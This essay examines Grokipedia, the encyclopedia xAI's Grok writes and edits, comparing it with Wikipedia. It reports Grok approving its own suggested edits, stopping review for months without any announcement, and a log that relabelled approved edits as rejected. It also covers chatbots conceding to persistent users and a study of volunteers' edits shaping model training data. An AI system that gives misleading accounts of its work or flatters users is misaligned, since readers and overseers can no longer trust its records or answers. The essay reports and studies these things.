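Grok writes the articles on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, and decides which changes to accept. On X, people still decide which of Grok's notes appear under a post. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest edits. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions, which preserves part of the record that Wikipedia makes visible, but the site has no editors who argue with one another. It also had no working reviewer for about five months of 2026.

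### How Grok writes and changes an article

Grokipedia started from Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text with credit. Musk said Grok would look at a page, determine "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrite it (Fortune, 2025). Where Grok left a page unchanged, a footer credits Wikipedia. The site had about 885,000 articles at launch and more than 6 million by August 2026.

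*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) modelled which Wikipedia pages went into the first version of Grokipedia and which of those Grok rewrote. With other features held constant, pages in the least-viewed group had a 0.5 per cent chance of inclusion, compared with 83 per cent for pages in the most-viewed group. Among the included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those where editors had recently reverted one another's changes. Grok therefore tended to replace the wording that Wikipedia's editors had fought over, and Grokipedia didn't include their talk pages.

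To change an article, a registered reader highlights a passage and submits a suggestion. The log first lists it as "in review". Grok then marks it "approved" or "rejected" and gives an explanation. An approved change should later be marked "implemented".

Suppose Ana, the editor from the Brannock example, finds that Grokipedia gives the death toll as 212. She highlights the sentence, proposes "about 400" and mentions the historian's book, which may not have been available to Grok. If Grok approves, the sentence changes for every reader. Ben can submit a suggestion to change it back, but he and Ana don't have to answer each other, and nobody can call in uninvolved editors. The log would record both requests and Grok's decision on each, but not the kind of discussion Wikipedia would have.

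### The first months

In November 2025 PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, found no feature that let readers see which edits Grokipedia had made. By January Grokipedia had a public feed of its edits. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University copied that feed and analysed edits from October to January.

Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Ronald Robertson of Stanford report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026) that the median suggested edit to Grokipedia got a decision in about three minutes. They describe the early log as a mix of genuine corrections, spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically.

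The Tow Center's account in CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), reports that edits suggested by Grok rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Many of these seemed to come from the day's news or from trending topics on X. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people.

Some of Grok's refusals were sensible. It proposed adding to the article on Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement". A Wikipedia editor could have given the same reason. But on 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the US government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, although the batch released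 the day before mentioned him several times.

Grok may misread a news story in the same way when it drafts a change and when it checks that change, so an acceptance rate of two-thirds doesn't show that the review is independent.

Grokipedia's early contributors had different interests from Wikipedia's editors. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site in Grokipedia's first weeks. On Wikipedia, the pages that drew the largest share of editors were about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died, and Zohran Mamdani, who had just won an election. On Grokipedia, they were about Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change. The difference may partly reflect who tries a new Musk product in its first month.

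### The halt in April 2026

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a routine update. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had begun selling shares to the public on 12 June, but its Grokipedia article didn't mention this. Other users had already suggested the same update, some the day after the sale began, and all the suggestions were still waiting.

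DiResta and Robertson needed a large sample of popular pages, where activity was most likely, to find out how far the problem went. Grokipedia does not publish a popularity ranking, but when a user enters a word, its search box lists the most-viewed pages with that word in the title. They searched for the 10,000 most common words from the titles of 5.9 million pages and collected the results, which gave them more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had received at least one suggested edit, and the logs for those pages contained 225,496 suggested edits.

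Grok had not accepted or rejected a correction on any of the sampled pages in the previous three months. Its last decisions on the ChatGPT article were on 24 April, when it approved 12 edits submitted that day. The sample included the largest political articles and one on a second-division football club. It leans towards popular pages, but Grok is unlikely to have kept working only on the unpopular ones.

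DiResta and Robertson checked whether Grok had gone on changing articles without the edits showing in the visible queue. They found about 480 articles with copies from before and after 24 April in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The main text had not changed in any of them.

Before the halt, Grok had approved 76.5 per cent of the factual edits, and factual edits made up 97 per cent of all submissions. DiResta and Robertson conclude that junk hadn't overwhelmed the system. The 97 per cent is weak support for this, because "factual" describes the type of edit, and such an edit can still be false. The approval rate is better evidence, since it shows that Grok was accepting most submissions until the halt.

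The backlog had reached 13,002 suggestions by August. People had continued to submit about 216 a week, or roughly 3,000 over the 14 weeks since the halt. If the two figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog must predate the halt, so Grok was apparently leaving thousands of suggestions undecided even when the system was supposed to be running.

The automated accounts had also stopped in stages. Two of them, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had submitted 57.8 per cent of all the suggestions in the sample, and they stopped between March and the middle of April. The order suggests that something changed inside xAI before it affected readers. But DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether the company was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project.

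Thirteen users had submitted 42.6 per cent of the site's human suggestions, and the most active had submitted more than 8,000. In June one frequent contributor complained that the review system had been stuck for over 50 days. He wrote on X that someone he took to be an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

### Approved edits that became rejected

When DiResta and Robertson compared the live logs with the Tow Center's copy, they also found that many edits Grok had once accepted now appeared as rejected.

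The cause seems to have been a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Grokipedia's software ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. When the rewrite replaced those passages, the software could no longer find them, so it changed the old verdicts to "rejected" and attached the message "Highlighted section not found".

Several articles still contained changes that the log now listed as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales received ten edits in the site's first week, and the Tow Center's copy records all ten as approved. The log now lists nine of them as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. A reader who relied on the log would wrongly conclude that Grok had rejected nearly all the edits and that the article did not include them.

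Grokipedia's software stored a verdict that depended on text elsewhere, and then changed that text. This can't happen in the same way in Wikipedia's revision history, where a later rewrite leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

The relabelling also makes the audit's figures less certain. If DiResta and Robertson took the verdicts from the live site, some of the edits they counted as rejected were originally accepted, and the true approval rate before the halt was higher than 76.5 per cent.

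Nobody could have discovered the relabelling from Grokipedia alone. The public feed was working on 12 January but returned an error page by 5 March. The evidence survived because the Tow Center, a university research centre, had copied the feed for another purpose.

### What has happened since August

CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had begun to recheck some Grokipedia articles and process users' suggestions again. Someone who submitted a correction on 1 May, a week after the halt, would have waited nearly five months for this processing to resume.

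The restart has not made the articles reliable. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked the two Grokipedia articles under his name. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that one of them merges his life with that of a baseball player and coach of the same name, who died in 2002. According to that article, he managed the Chicago White Sox and later won a Pulitzer Prize.

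The other article is really about him, and he found 32 errors in it. Only seven were outright inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College. Both articles are labelled "fact-checked by Grok". This is only one man's entry, but he is a professional fact-checker and its subject, so few people are better placed to check it.

### Comparisons with Wikipedia

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin made the largest academic comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia. In November 2025 they downloaded 17,790 pairs of articles, starting from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia. They first described the results in a preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), and published a later version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026.

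Grokipedia's articles were longer than Wikipedia's, averaging 7,662 words against 6,280, but had fewer references per 1,000 words, 21 against 35. At those rates, an article of average length would have about 160 references on Grokipedia and 220 on Wikipedia. A standard readability formula put Grokipedia's prose at the level of a university student and Wikipedia's at the level of a 16-year-old.

In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), the sampled articles fell into two groups, with 66 per cent moving well away from Wikipedia and the rest staying close to it. Other analysts have described most of Grokipedia as copied or lightly paraphrased. Both can be right, because the Dublin sample consists of heavily edited pages, which Grok was most likely to rewrite.

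The team measured political leaning with a database that scores news outlets from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and averaged the scores across an article's links to those outlets. Suppose Wikipedia's article on a strike links four times to an outlet scored −0.4 and once to one scored +0.4. Its average is −0.24. If Grokipedia's version links to each outlet twice, its average is zero, which is 0.24 to the right of Wikipedia's.

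Overall, both encyclopedias leaned similarly towards left-leaning outlets, but Grokipedia shifted to the right on religion, history, literature and art. This doesn't fit Musk's promise to correct Wikipedia's bias throughout, or the simplest version of his critics' case, that all of Grokipedia is right-wing.

The method scores outlets, not how an article uses them, so an article that cites a right-wing website to refute it is scored as further right. The scores also reflect American politics and cover only some outlets. Yasseri and Mohammadi point out that their similarity measures don't test accuracy. Two articles on Brannock that were identical except for the death toll would score as almost perfectly similar, even though only the toll is in dispute.

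Alexios Mantzarlis, of the publication Indicator, checked Grokipedia's sources against Wikipedia's ratings. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports Mantzarlis's results for controversial subjects. On these subjects, 85 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors call generally unreliable, compared with 53 per cent of Wikipedia's. For blacklisted sources, the figures were 22 and 2 per cent.

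Anyone who thinks those ratings are slanted will not accept them as a standard, and a longer article has more chances to include one bad source. The blacklist gap is harder to dismiss. DiResta also told Lawfare that Grokipedia in some places cites Infowars, a website known for conspiracy theories, which readers can doubt as a source without relying on Wikipedia's list.

Grokipedia also relies more than Wikipedia on what people write about themselves. A writer in Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in the Grokipedia article about him led to his own website, compared with three of 29 on Wikipedia. Some citations don't support the text. PolitiFact found that a citation for the death of the singer Feist's father led to a 2017 list of Canadian indie rock songs, which didn't mention him and came out while he was still alive.

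In a July 2026 study by Vlahos and colleagues, four models rated the text of articles about 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. The ratings ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The team also matched each politician with the scores experts had given their party on nine ideological questions.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
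|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 90% |

All four judges, including Grok, found Wikipedia more neutral. Grokipedia's articles on politicians scored 0.22 points more favourably for each standard deviation their party was further to the economic right, while Wikipedia's showed no significant effect. Politicians from parties more liberal on gay rights scored 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia and 0.10 lower on Grokipedia. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but ideology explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's scores and only 6 per cent in Wikipedia's.

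Vlahos and colleagues think Grok's assessment of Grokipedia shows that the slant is in the text, not in the models judging it. That may not follow, since training could have biased all four models towards Wikipedia's style. The four gave the same score on only 24 per cent of articles, though their scores were usually within a point of each other.

The judges also saw no sources, so they couldn't tell whether an article that praised a finance minister was biased or fairly reflected what economists wrote. A party's score is only a rough guide to any one member's views.

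The Dublin study and Vlahos and colleagues also tested different versions of Grokipedia. The average article in the sample of politicians shrank from about 15,500 words in version 0.1, which earlier studies used, to 6,500 in version 0.2. Some findings about length and sourcing may no longer hold, and all of these samples predate the September restart.

### The case for an AI encyclopedia

Grokipedia's faults don't settle whether a model should write an encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson, who exposed its breakdown, say many of its articles are thorough and well organised. DiResta told Lawfare that the article about her was "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane".

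The easiest argument for Grokipedia is its coverage. It reached more than 6 million articles in under a year, about as many as Hadad and colleagues count on English Wikipedia, which volunteers have been building since 2001. At first nearly every article had the same title as a Wikipedia page, so most of the early growth added no new subjects, and millions of the minor pages get no visits. The gain is clearer within articles. Adair says Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no mistakes but gives too much space to trivial events and too little to larger ones, and includes no criticism of his work. Grok's 5,600-word version is repetitive and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, but it includes obscure details and context that Wikipedia's lacks. Adair thinks Wikipedia's overworked editors could use a model to find such material.

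The argument from speed is weaker than it sounds. An ordinary Wikipedia edit takes effect as soon as somebody saves it, so Grokipedia, at three minutes, was slower for simple corrections even when it worked. It settled disputes much faster than a request for comment does, but it did so by leaving out the discussion.

Because Grok is the only reviewer, people who want to slant a Grokipedia article can't outvote it by recruiting supporters, but they also have only one reviewer to get past. Wording that gets one edit past Grok may work on a thousand articles, whereas a campaign on Wikipedia has to get past different editors on each one.

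A second, independent encyclopedia might also act as a check on Wikipedia, which studies suggest leans modestly left on American politics, and could show its editors what they had left out. Grokipedia is poorly suited to this because it started from Wikipedia's text and departs from it in ways that its owner's opinions might explain. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees it as a return to an older model of top-down control. Larry Sanger might have been expected to welcome a rival to Wikipedia, but in *Grokipedia*, his first look at the site, he traced several of its mistakes to bad sources that Grok could not recognise as unreliable.

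Grokipedia could still have a smaller use, helping Wikipedia editors find passages to check. Where the two encyclopedias disagree about a politician, at least one of the articles probably reflects a choice that deserves another look. An editor could go through a list of these disagreements and check the sources again, without adopting Grok's wording.

### What a log needs

The halt also affected people who didn't read Grokipedia. In March 2026 Ahrefs, a company that analyses web searches, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from other AI products, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Still, an assistant that drew on a frozen article in July could repeat April's facts as current. A person with a false biography on Grokipedia had no way to get it corrected on the site.

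The number of people who read Grokipedia directly is uncertain. Similarweb, a traffic analyst, estimated 6.7 million visits in June, while Grokipedia's counter showed 83 million views of its Barack Obama article since October 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the counter includes a large number of automated requests.

The public log let two outsiders date the halt almost to the day, but they had to collect hundreds of thousands of pages to establish something that xAI could have announced in one sentence on the homepage. After 14 March, the log was no longer a reliable record of what Grok had decided. If the owner's software can rewrite a log, someone else needs to keep a copy.

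Even with a perfect log, the SpaceX article would have been updated only if someone acted on the suggestions, and xAI had made no commitment that anyone would. Wikipedia doesn't oblige its volunteers to act either, but any editor can usually make a change, so the work doesn't depend on one person. On Grokipedia, only Grok could change the text. An encyclopedia built that way needs an identifiable person or team who must answer suggestions within a set time and tell contributors when the reviewer is switched off.

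## What happens to corrections when readers leave Wikipedia

A single reader can notice and fix a mistake on Wikipedia, whereas a correction on Grokipedia had to wait for Grok. But that reader has to visit the page, and Wikipedia is losing visitors, partly to products that answer questions with its text.

### Why one correction protects everyone

Suppose the Brannock article gives the wrong year for the dam's construction, and each reader independently has a probability p of noticing and correcting it. The chance that one reader leaves the error alone is 1 − p, so the chance that n readers all leave it alone is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that somebody fixes it is therefore:

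*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If one reader in 10,000 would fix the error (p = 0.0001) and 50,000 people read the page, the chance that someone fixes it is about 99 per cent. On average, about 9,900 readers see the wrong year. The other 40,000 or so see the right one, though hardly any of them check it.

Suppose 50,000 people ask a chat assistant in private and all get the same wrong year. At the same rate, five of them correct the assistant and perhaps get a better reply, but the other 49,995 still have the wrong year.

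Nobody knows the value of p. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that Wikipedia has about 273,000 editors and 1.5 billion monthly readers, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. Those editors may change anything on the site, so the chance that a reader fixes one particular error must usually be much lower than one in 5,500. If p were 0.00001, 50,000 readers would have only a 39 per cent chance of fixing the error. For an error that only a specialist would recognise, such as a death toll that leaves out unregistered labourers, p may be close to zero. The formula also assumes that corrections stay in place, but corrections to contested claims often don't.

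A company that runs an assistant could in principle do better than Wikipedia. Users of one model get many of the same errors, so by acting on a single report the company could fix the answer for all of them. If q is the chance that it acts on any given report, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. If p is 0.0001 and the company acts on one report in a hundred, 50,000 users have a 5 per cent chance of getting the error fixed, and 5 million have a 99 per cent chance.

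The largest assistants may well have that many users asking about a popular subject. But outsiders can't know q unless companies publish their corrections. Errors are also harder to repair, because a model has no single sentence to edit. The company has to retrain the model, add an instruction or change what the assistant retrieves, and a fix that works for one wording of the question may fail for another.

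### How many readers have left

In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) note in the Pew Research Center article *Wikipedia at 25* that the Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries.

The figure depends on telling people from bots. *Investigate rise in May 2025 unique devices and reader metrics* (2025), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where staff and volunteers track technical problems, reported that page views by apparent humans in May 2025 were 9 per cent higher than the previous year. Views from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion. The Foundation then improved its bot detection, reclassified several months of 2025 traffic, and found that many of these visitors were bots built to pass as people. Without them, page views had fallen. If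 the Foundation didn't apply the new rules to 2024 as well, undetected bots in that year's figures would make the fall look larger than it was.

In *Wikipedia at 25*, a separate essay in The Signpost, Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, counts 194 billion page views across all Wikimedia projects in 2016 and 177 billion in 2025, a fall of 9 per cent. He calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and mainly blames younger people's habit of scrolling instead of searching. His totals fit that explanation rather badly. If views fell by 8 per cent over the whole of 2025, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, and nearly all of the nine-year decline came in the last year. Henner could reply that the number of internet users grew by 83 per cent over the same nine years, so views per internet user were falling even while total views held steady.

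These are imperfect measurements, but the Foundation's statement that traffic from Google is in "structural decline" is partly a forecast, because it implies that the readers won't come back. The Signpost (2026) reports that the Foundation aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10 per cent by the end of December, but this target doesn't show how large the drop has been.

### How much of the fall AI caused

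The best evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but only began doing so in the European Union in 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used that gap to compare search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German.

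Before the change, the average English article in the sample got 4,222 search visits a month. Afterwards it got 3,559, or 84.30 per cent as many. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 89.16 per cent as many. The season or a general change in people's habits could explain the fall that both languages share. Relative to German, English traffic fell by 5.45 per cent (84.30 / 89.16 = 0.9455). A similar comparison with French gave 4.82 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

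The size of the effect is less certain than those decimals suggest. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5 per cent, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan trust it less because the readership is more different and the period shorter. The German and French results would stop being statistically significant if English had drifted away from the other languages for some unrelated reason by about half as much as the largest shift before May 2024. The effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger than 5 per cent, because Google showed summaries for only some searches and only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the study's use of referrals as a measure.

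The evidence on chatbots is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-3.5 write versions of popular, recently created articles and scored how closely they resembled the originals. Among articles up to six months old, monthly views of those GPT-3.5 could imitate well fell by about 29,000 relative to the others after ChatGPT's launch. But this gap opened because views of the others rose, while views of the well-imitated articles barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it would have been bad at imitating articles about later news. Those articles may have gained readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

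### The paradox of reuse

Dario Taraborelli, then a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, described the "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk. Search engines and other products use Wikipedia to answer questions, which gives people less reason to visit it. But Wikipedia gets its editors from its visitors, typically when someone reading an article spots a mistake and clicks "edit". If too few people visit, the articles get worse, and so do the products that rely on them.

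Researchers have measured the first half of this process, the loss of visits, but they have much less evidence that it has reduced editing. Lyu and colleagues found about seven fewer edits a month on the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate, relative to the others, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covered twelve language editions and found little sign of an effect on edits or the number of editors. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing found so far as "muted".

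The number of editors began to fall long before ChatGPT. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) followed English Wikipedia for nearly 25 years and found that the number of people editing articles each month had fallen by 69 per cent from its peak. Just after ChatGPT's release, edits to policy and other project pages fell by 22 per cent relative to article edits, but the long-term trend didn't change. The study used article edits as its baseline, so it would have missed the effect of AI if AI had reduced editing and discussion equally.

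Editing may have held up because the first readers to leave wanted a quick fact and would never have edited. It may also be too early to see the effect, since many of today's editors joined years ago. Henner reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 per cent. More of the work now depends on existing editors.

The formula for corrections shows where a loss of readers would matter most. In the table, p is assumed to stay at 0.0001 while the number of readers falls by 8 per cent.

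| Readers before the fall | Chance of a correction before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Popular articles can lose some readers and still have enough to correct their errors. Errors in obscure articles were already unlikely to be corrected, and that chance falls almost in proportion to the number of readers.

Disputes need more people than simple corrections do. One reader can correct a wrong year, but renaming the Gaza article took dozens of editors two months. Reeves and colleagues found that the share of active users who edit project pages, which include policies and the noticeboards where editors settle the hardest arguments, fell from 9.7 per cent at its peak to 3.5 per cent in June 2025. The share who use article talk pages fell only from 9.7 to 9.2 per cent.

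### The rule on AI text, and paid access

Model-written text gives the remaining volunteers more work, because someone can generate an article in a minute and leave them to check every citation. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors accepted a rule that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) says the earlier guideline covered only new articles written from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it.

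Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, but heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that they must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation and must check the original's sources.

The rule also helps keep one model's mistakes out of the text that later models learn from. That contamination seems small so far. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of language models on articles at about 1 per cent in certain categories. The rule will be hard to enforce because editors often can't prove that a model wrote a competent paragraph. Henner thinks hostility to AI among Wikipedia's volunteers is "strategic malpractice". He wrote his essay with help from Claude,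 and The Signpost put a warning about this at the top.

The Foundation is also asking AI companies for money. Anyone may copy Wikipedia's text for free, but companies can pay for fast, reliable and well-formatted access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that the Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows some automated copying. Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, so the Foundation has a good case for charging AI companies.

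These payments can cover server costs and replace some lost donations, but they don't bring back readers who might have corrected an article. To attract them, the Foundation plans to promote its apps, make editing on phones easier and give beginners dashboards that suggest tasks. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Foundation presented its strategy at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference. It is too soon to know whether any of these plans will work.

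### Editing Wikipedia to influence models

A correction on Wikipedia can still help people who never visit the site. An assistant that retrieves the corrected page can use the new text at once, while a model that learned the error in training may repeat it until its developer trains a new one. Advocates can also edit Wikipedia to spread the facts they care about to people who use assistants.

Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group, has made 125 edits on 115 pages, adding facts about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as McDonald's and the US senator Dianne Feinstein. In 2026 three researchers tested whether these edits could influence language models. They used two small open models from Meta, 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores Aldi has.

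In the first test, they paired 36 of the group's sections with other sections from the same articles. They then calculated how training on each section would adjust the model's internal numbers, and whether that adjustment would help with each question. The group's sections filled 68 per cent of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and about half for the other questions, as expected by chance.

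In the second test, the researchers trained a model on 118 of the group's texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia texts, then estimated how much removing each one would affect its answers. The ten most influential texts for animal-welfare questions all came from the group, and the same was true when they retrained the model with the texts in four other orders. Specific, dated facts, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, tended to have the most influence.

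In the third test, they trained one copy of the model on each set of texts and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal-welfare text, the model scored 11.9 before this training and 8.4 after training on the group's edits. This drop was almost guaranteed, since training on a subject normally makes a model better at predicting text about it.

None of the tests examined what a chatbot tells its users. The group's texts made up half the training material in the second test, but they would be a tiny fraction of a commercial model's. The researchers argue that the effect on leading models would be only two to five times weaker, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and partly because the same facts appear elsewhere online. They didn't measure this, and their second reason weakens their case, because a model could have learned the facts from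 those other sources without the edits.

The study makes it plausible that a few volunteers can affect how a model handles a narrow subject, though it doesn't show that these volunteers have done so. The researchers describe the group's additions as relevant and accurate, but an accurate section can still break the due weight rule by taking up too much of an article. Other editors can shorten it the same day, but a model already trained on the longer version won't change until its developer trains it again.

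## Proposals for a public record of AI answers

Advocates who want chatbots to answer differently can edit Wikipedia and wait for the changes to reach the models, or they can argue with the chatbots directly. A reporter who has covered the origin of COVID-19 tried arguing with them and described the results in *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*.

Gemini and ChatGPT at first favoured a natural spillover from animals over a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. Gemini cited Wikipedia, whose article called an animal origin "most likely" and a lab leak "speculation". The reporter considers a leak at least as likely, and points to assessments by the FBI and the US Department of Energy, though many virologists think the evidence for an animal origin is much stronger. Gemini's answer became less firm after the first objection and conceded more over several rounds. ChatGPT's answer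 also changed, after a longer argument. Grok, which didn't use Wikipedia for this question, was less certain from the start.

It is hard to tell whether the answers got better or worse. The reporter told Gemini to change its answer only if it found the new points persuasive. But language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, as *Traditional sources can be questioned, traced, and evaluated; generative AI cannot* points out. A fairer test would be to open a new chat and argue just as hard that a leak was impossible. If Gemini agreed with that too, its concession to the reporter would mean very little.

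The argument did not help anyone else either. One reader commented that a new thread is "like talking to another person", so people have to make the same points again.

The table lists five ways to give such a dispute a public record. A research system called WikiChat comes close to the first, and AI companies have tried a version of the last by asking the public about their models' rules. The other three are hypothetical, though parts of them exist.

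| Design | What it would mainly restore | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers linked to the exact revision of a public page | Auditability, plus the page's own contestability | Slower and dearer answers; more reason to manipulate the page |
| A receipt with the model version, instructions and sources | Auditability of one answer | Privacy; disclosure of company secrets |
| A fixed set of questions, asked regularly | Auditability over time | Running costs; companies may train for the questions |
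| A public queue of corrections with reasoned decisions | Contestability | Staff time; floods of complaints |
| An outside body that hears disputes or sets rules | Accountability, if it can impose penalties | Delay; disputes over who sits on it |

### Answers tied to a page revision

*WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford chatbot that keeps only what Wikipedia supports. The chatbot searches a saved copy of English Wikipedia and summarises the relevant passages. Separately, a language model drafts an answer from its training. The software splits that draft into single claims, looks up two passages for each, and drops any claim the passages don't support. It then writes a reply from the summaries and the remaining claims. If nothing remains, it tells the user it isn't sure.

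About a third of the claims in the models' own drafts failed the check. In simulated conversations on 60 topics, human judges found that Wikipedia supported 97.3 per cent of WikiChat's claims, compared with 66.1 per cent for GPT-4 alone. The gap was widest on recent events and on subjects that few people read about. When 40 people each chatted with one of the two systems about a recent topic, the figures were 97.9 per cent for WikiChat and 42.9 per cent for GPT-4.

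GPT-4 had no search tool in these tests, so the comparison is a poor guide to today's assistants. The team assumed Wikipedia was factual and counted claims as accurate if Wikipedia supported them, so a chatbot that repeated a mistake in Wikipedia would score 100 per cent.

WikiChat used a copy of Wikipedia from 28 April 2023. A public service could link each sentence of an answer to the exact revision behind it, and the link would still open the same text years later. Someone who disliked the COVID-19 answer could read the version it came from, find the argument on the talk page, and object there.

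The reporter would probably hate this design. WikiChat's filter would remove any claim about a lab leak that the article didn't support, so one group of editors would decide every user's answer through their judgement of due weight. The article would also become a more valuable target for organised editing like that on the Gaza pages. The service could use only revisions that had stood for a week, which would give editors time to undo manipulation but would also delay honest corrections.

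Checking each claim made WikiChat slower and more expensive. The GPT-4 version cost 19.6 cents per claim, against 0.7 cents for GPT-4 alone, and took 27 seconds to reply instead of six. A much smaller model trained to imitate it replied in under eight seconds and scored 91.1 per cent. Prices have changed since 2023, but an assistant that checks every claim will still cost more than one that doesn't. Some users were also annoyed when WikiChat gave no direct answer, even though Wikipedia lacked the information they wanted.

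### A receipt for each answer

Each answer could come with a record of the model version, the time, the system prompt and any stored facts about the user that the software had added. The record would also list every page the search had retrieved, including those the answer didn't cite.

Gemini's receipt would show whether its search had found the FBI's assessment and ignored it, or had never found it. The receipt for its final answer would include the earlier rounds of argument, so anyone who saw a screenshot of Gemini conceding the point would know how hard the reporter had pushed.

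A receipt can't list what a model learned in training. The reporter blames Wikipedia for Gemini's first answer because Gemini cited it, but the model could have learned the same view from thousands of other pages.

Publishing all records of AI answers would seriously harm privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that chats Claude users had shared began appearing in web searches in July 2026. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, thought that Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. A public log would also expose people who had never shared their chats.

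The company could instead give the receipt to the user and publish only its hash, the kind of short code that researchers use to spot identical revisions on Wikipedia. It would add a random number to each receipt before hashing it, so that nobody could discover the contents by hashing guesses. If the user later released the receipt, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that neither side had altered the text.

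A matching hash proves that a receipt hasn't changed, but not that it was complete. xAI published Grok's prompts but left out the line about not being afraid to offend people. To check for omissions, an auditor with access to a company's servers would have to compare a sample of receipts with what the model had received. This would also suit companies that consider their prompts trade secrets, because the auditor could see the full text while the user saw a summary.

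### The same questions every week

Receipts help one user at a time. An independent laboratory could track what an assistant tells everyone else by asking it 500 contested questions every Monday and publishing any changes in its answers. Full Fact ran a small version of this, asking questions daily for ten weeks.

Saving one answer to each question would be nearly useless. Suppose an assistant calls an animal origin most likely in 80 per cent of its answers and leaves the question open in the other 20 per cent. Even if nothing changes, the answers from two successive Mondays will disagree 32 per cent of the time:

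*(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32*

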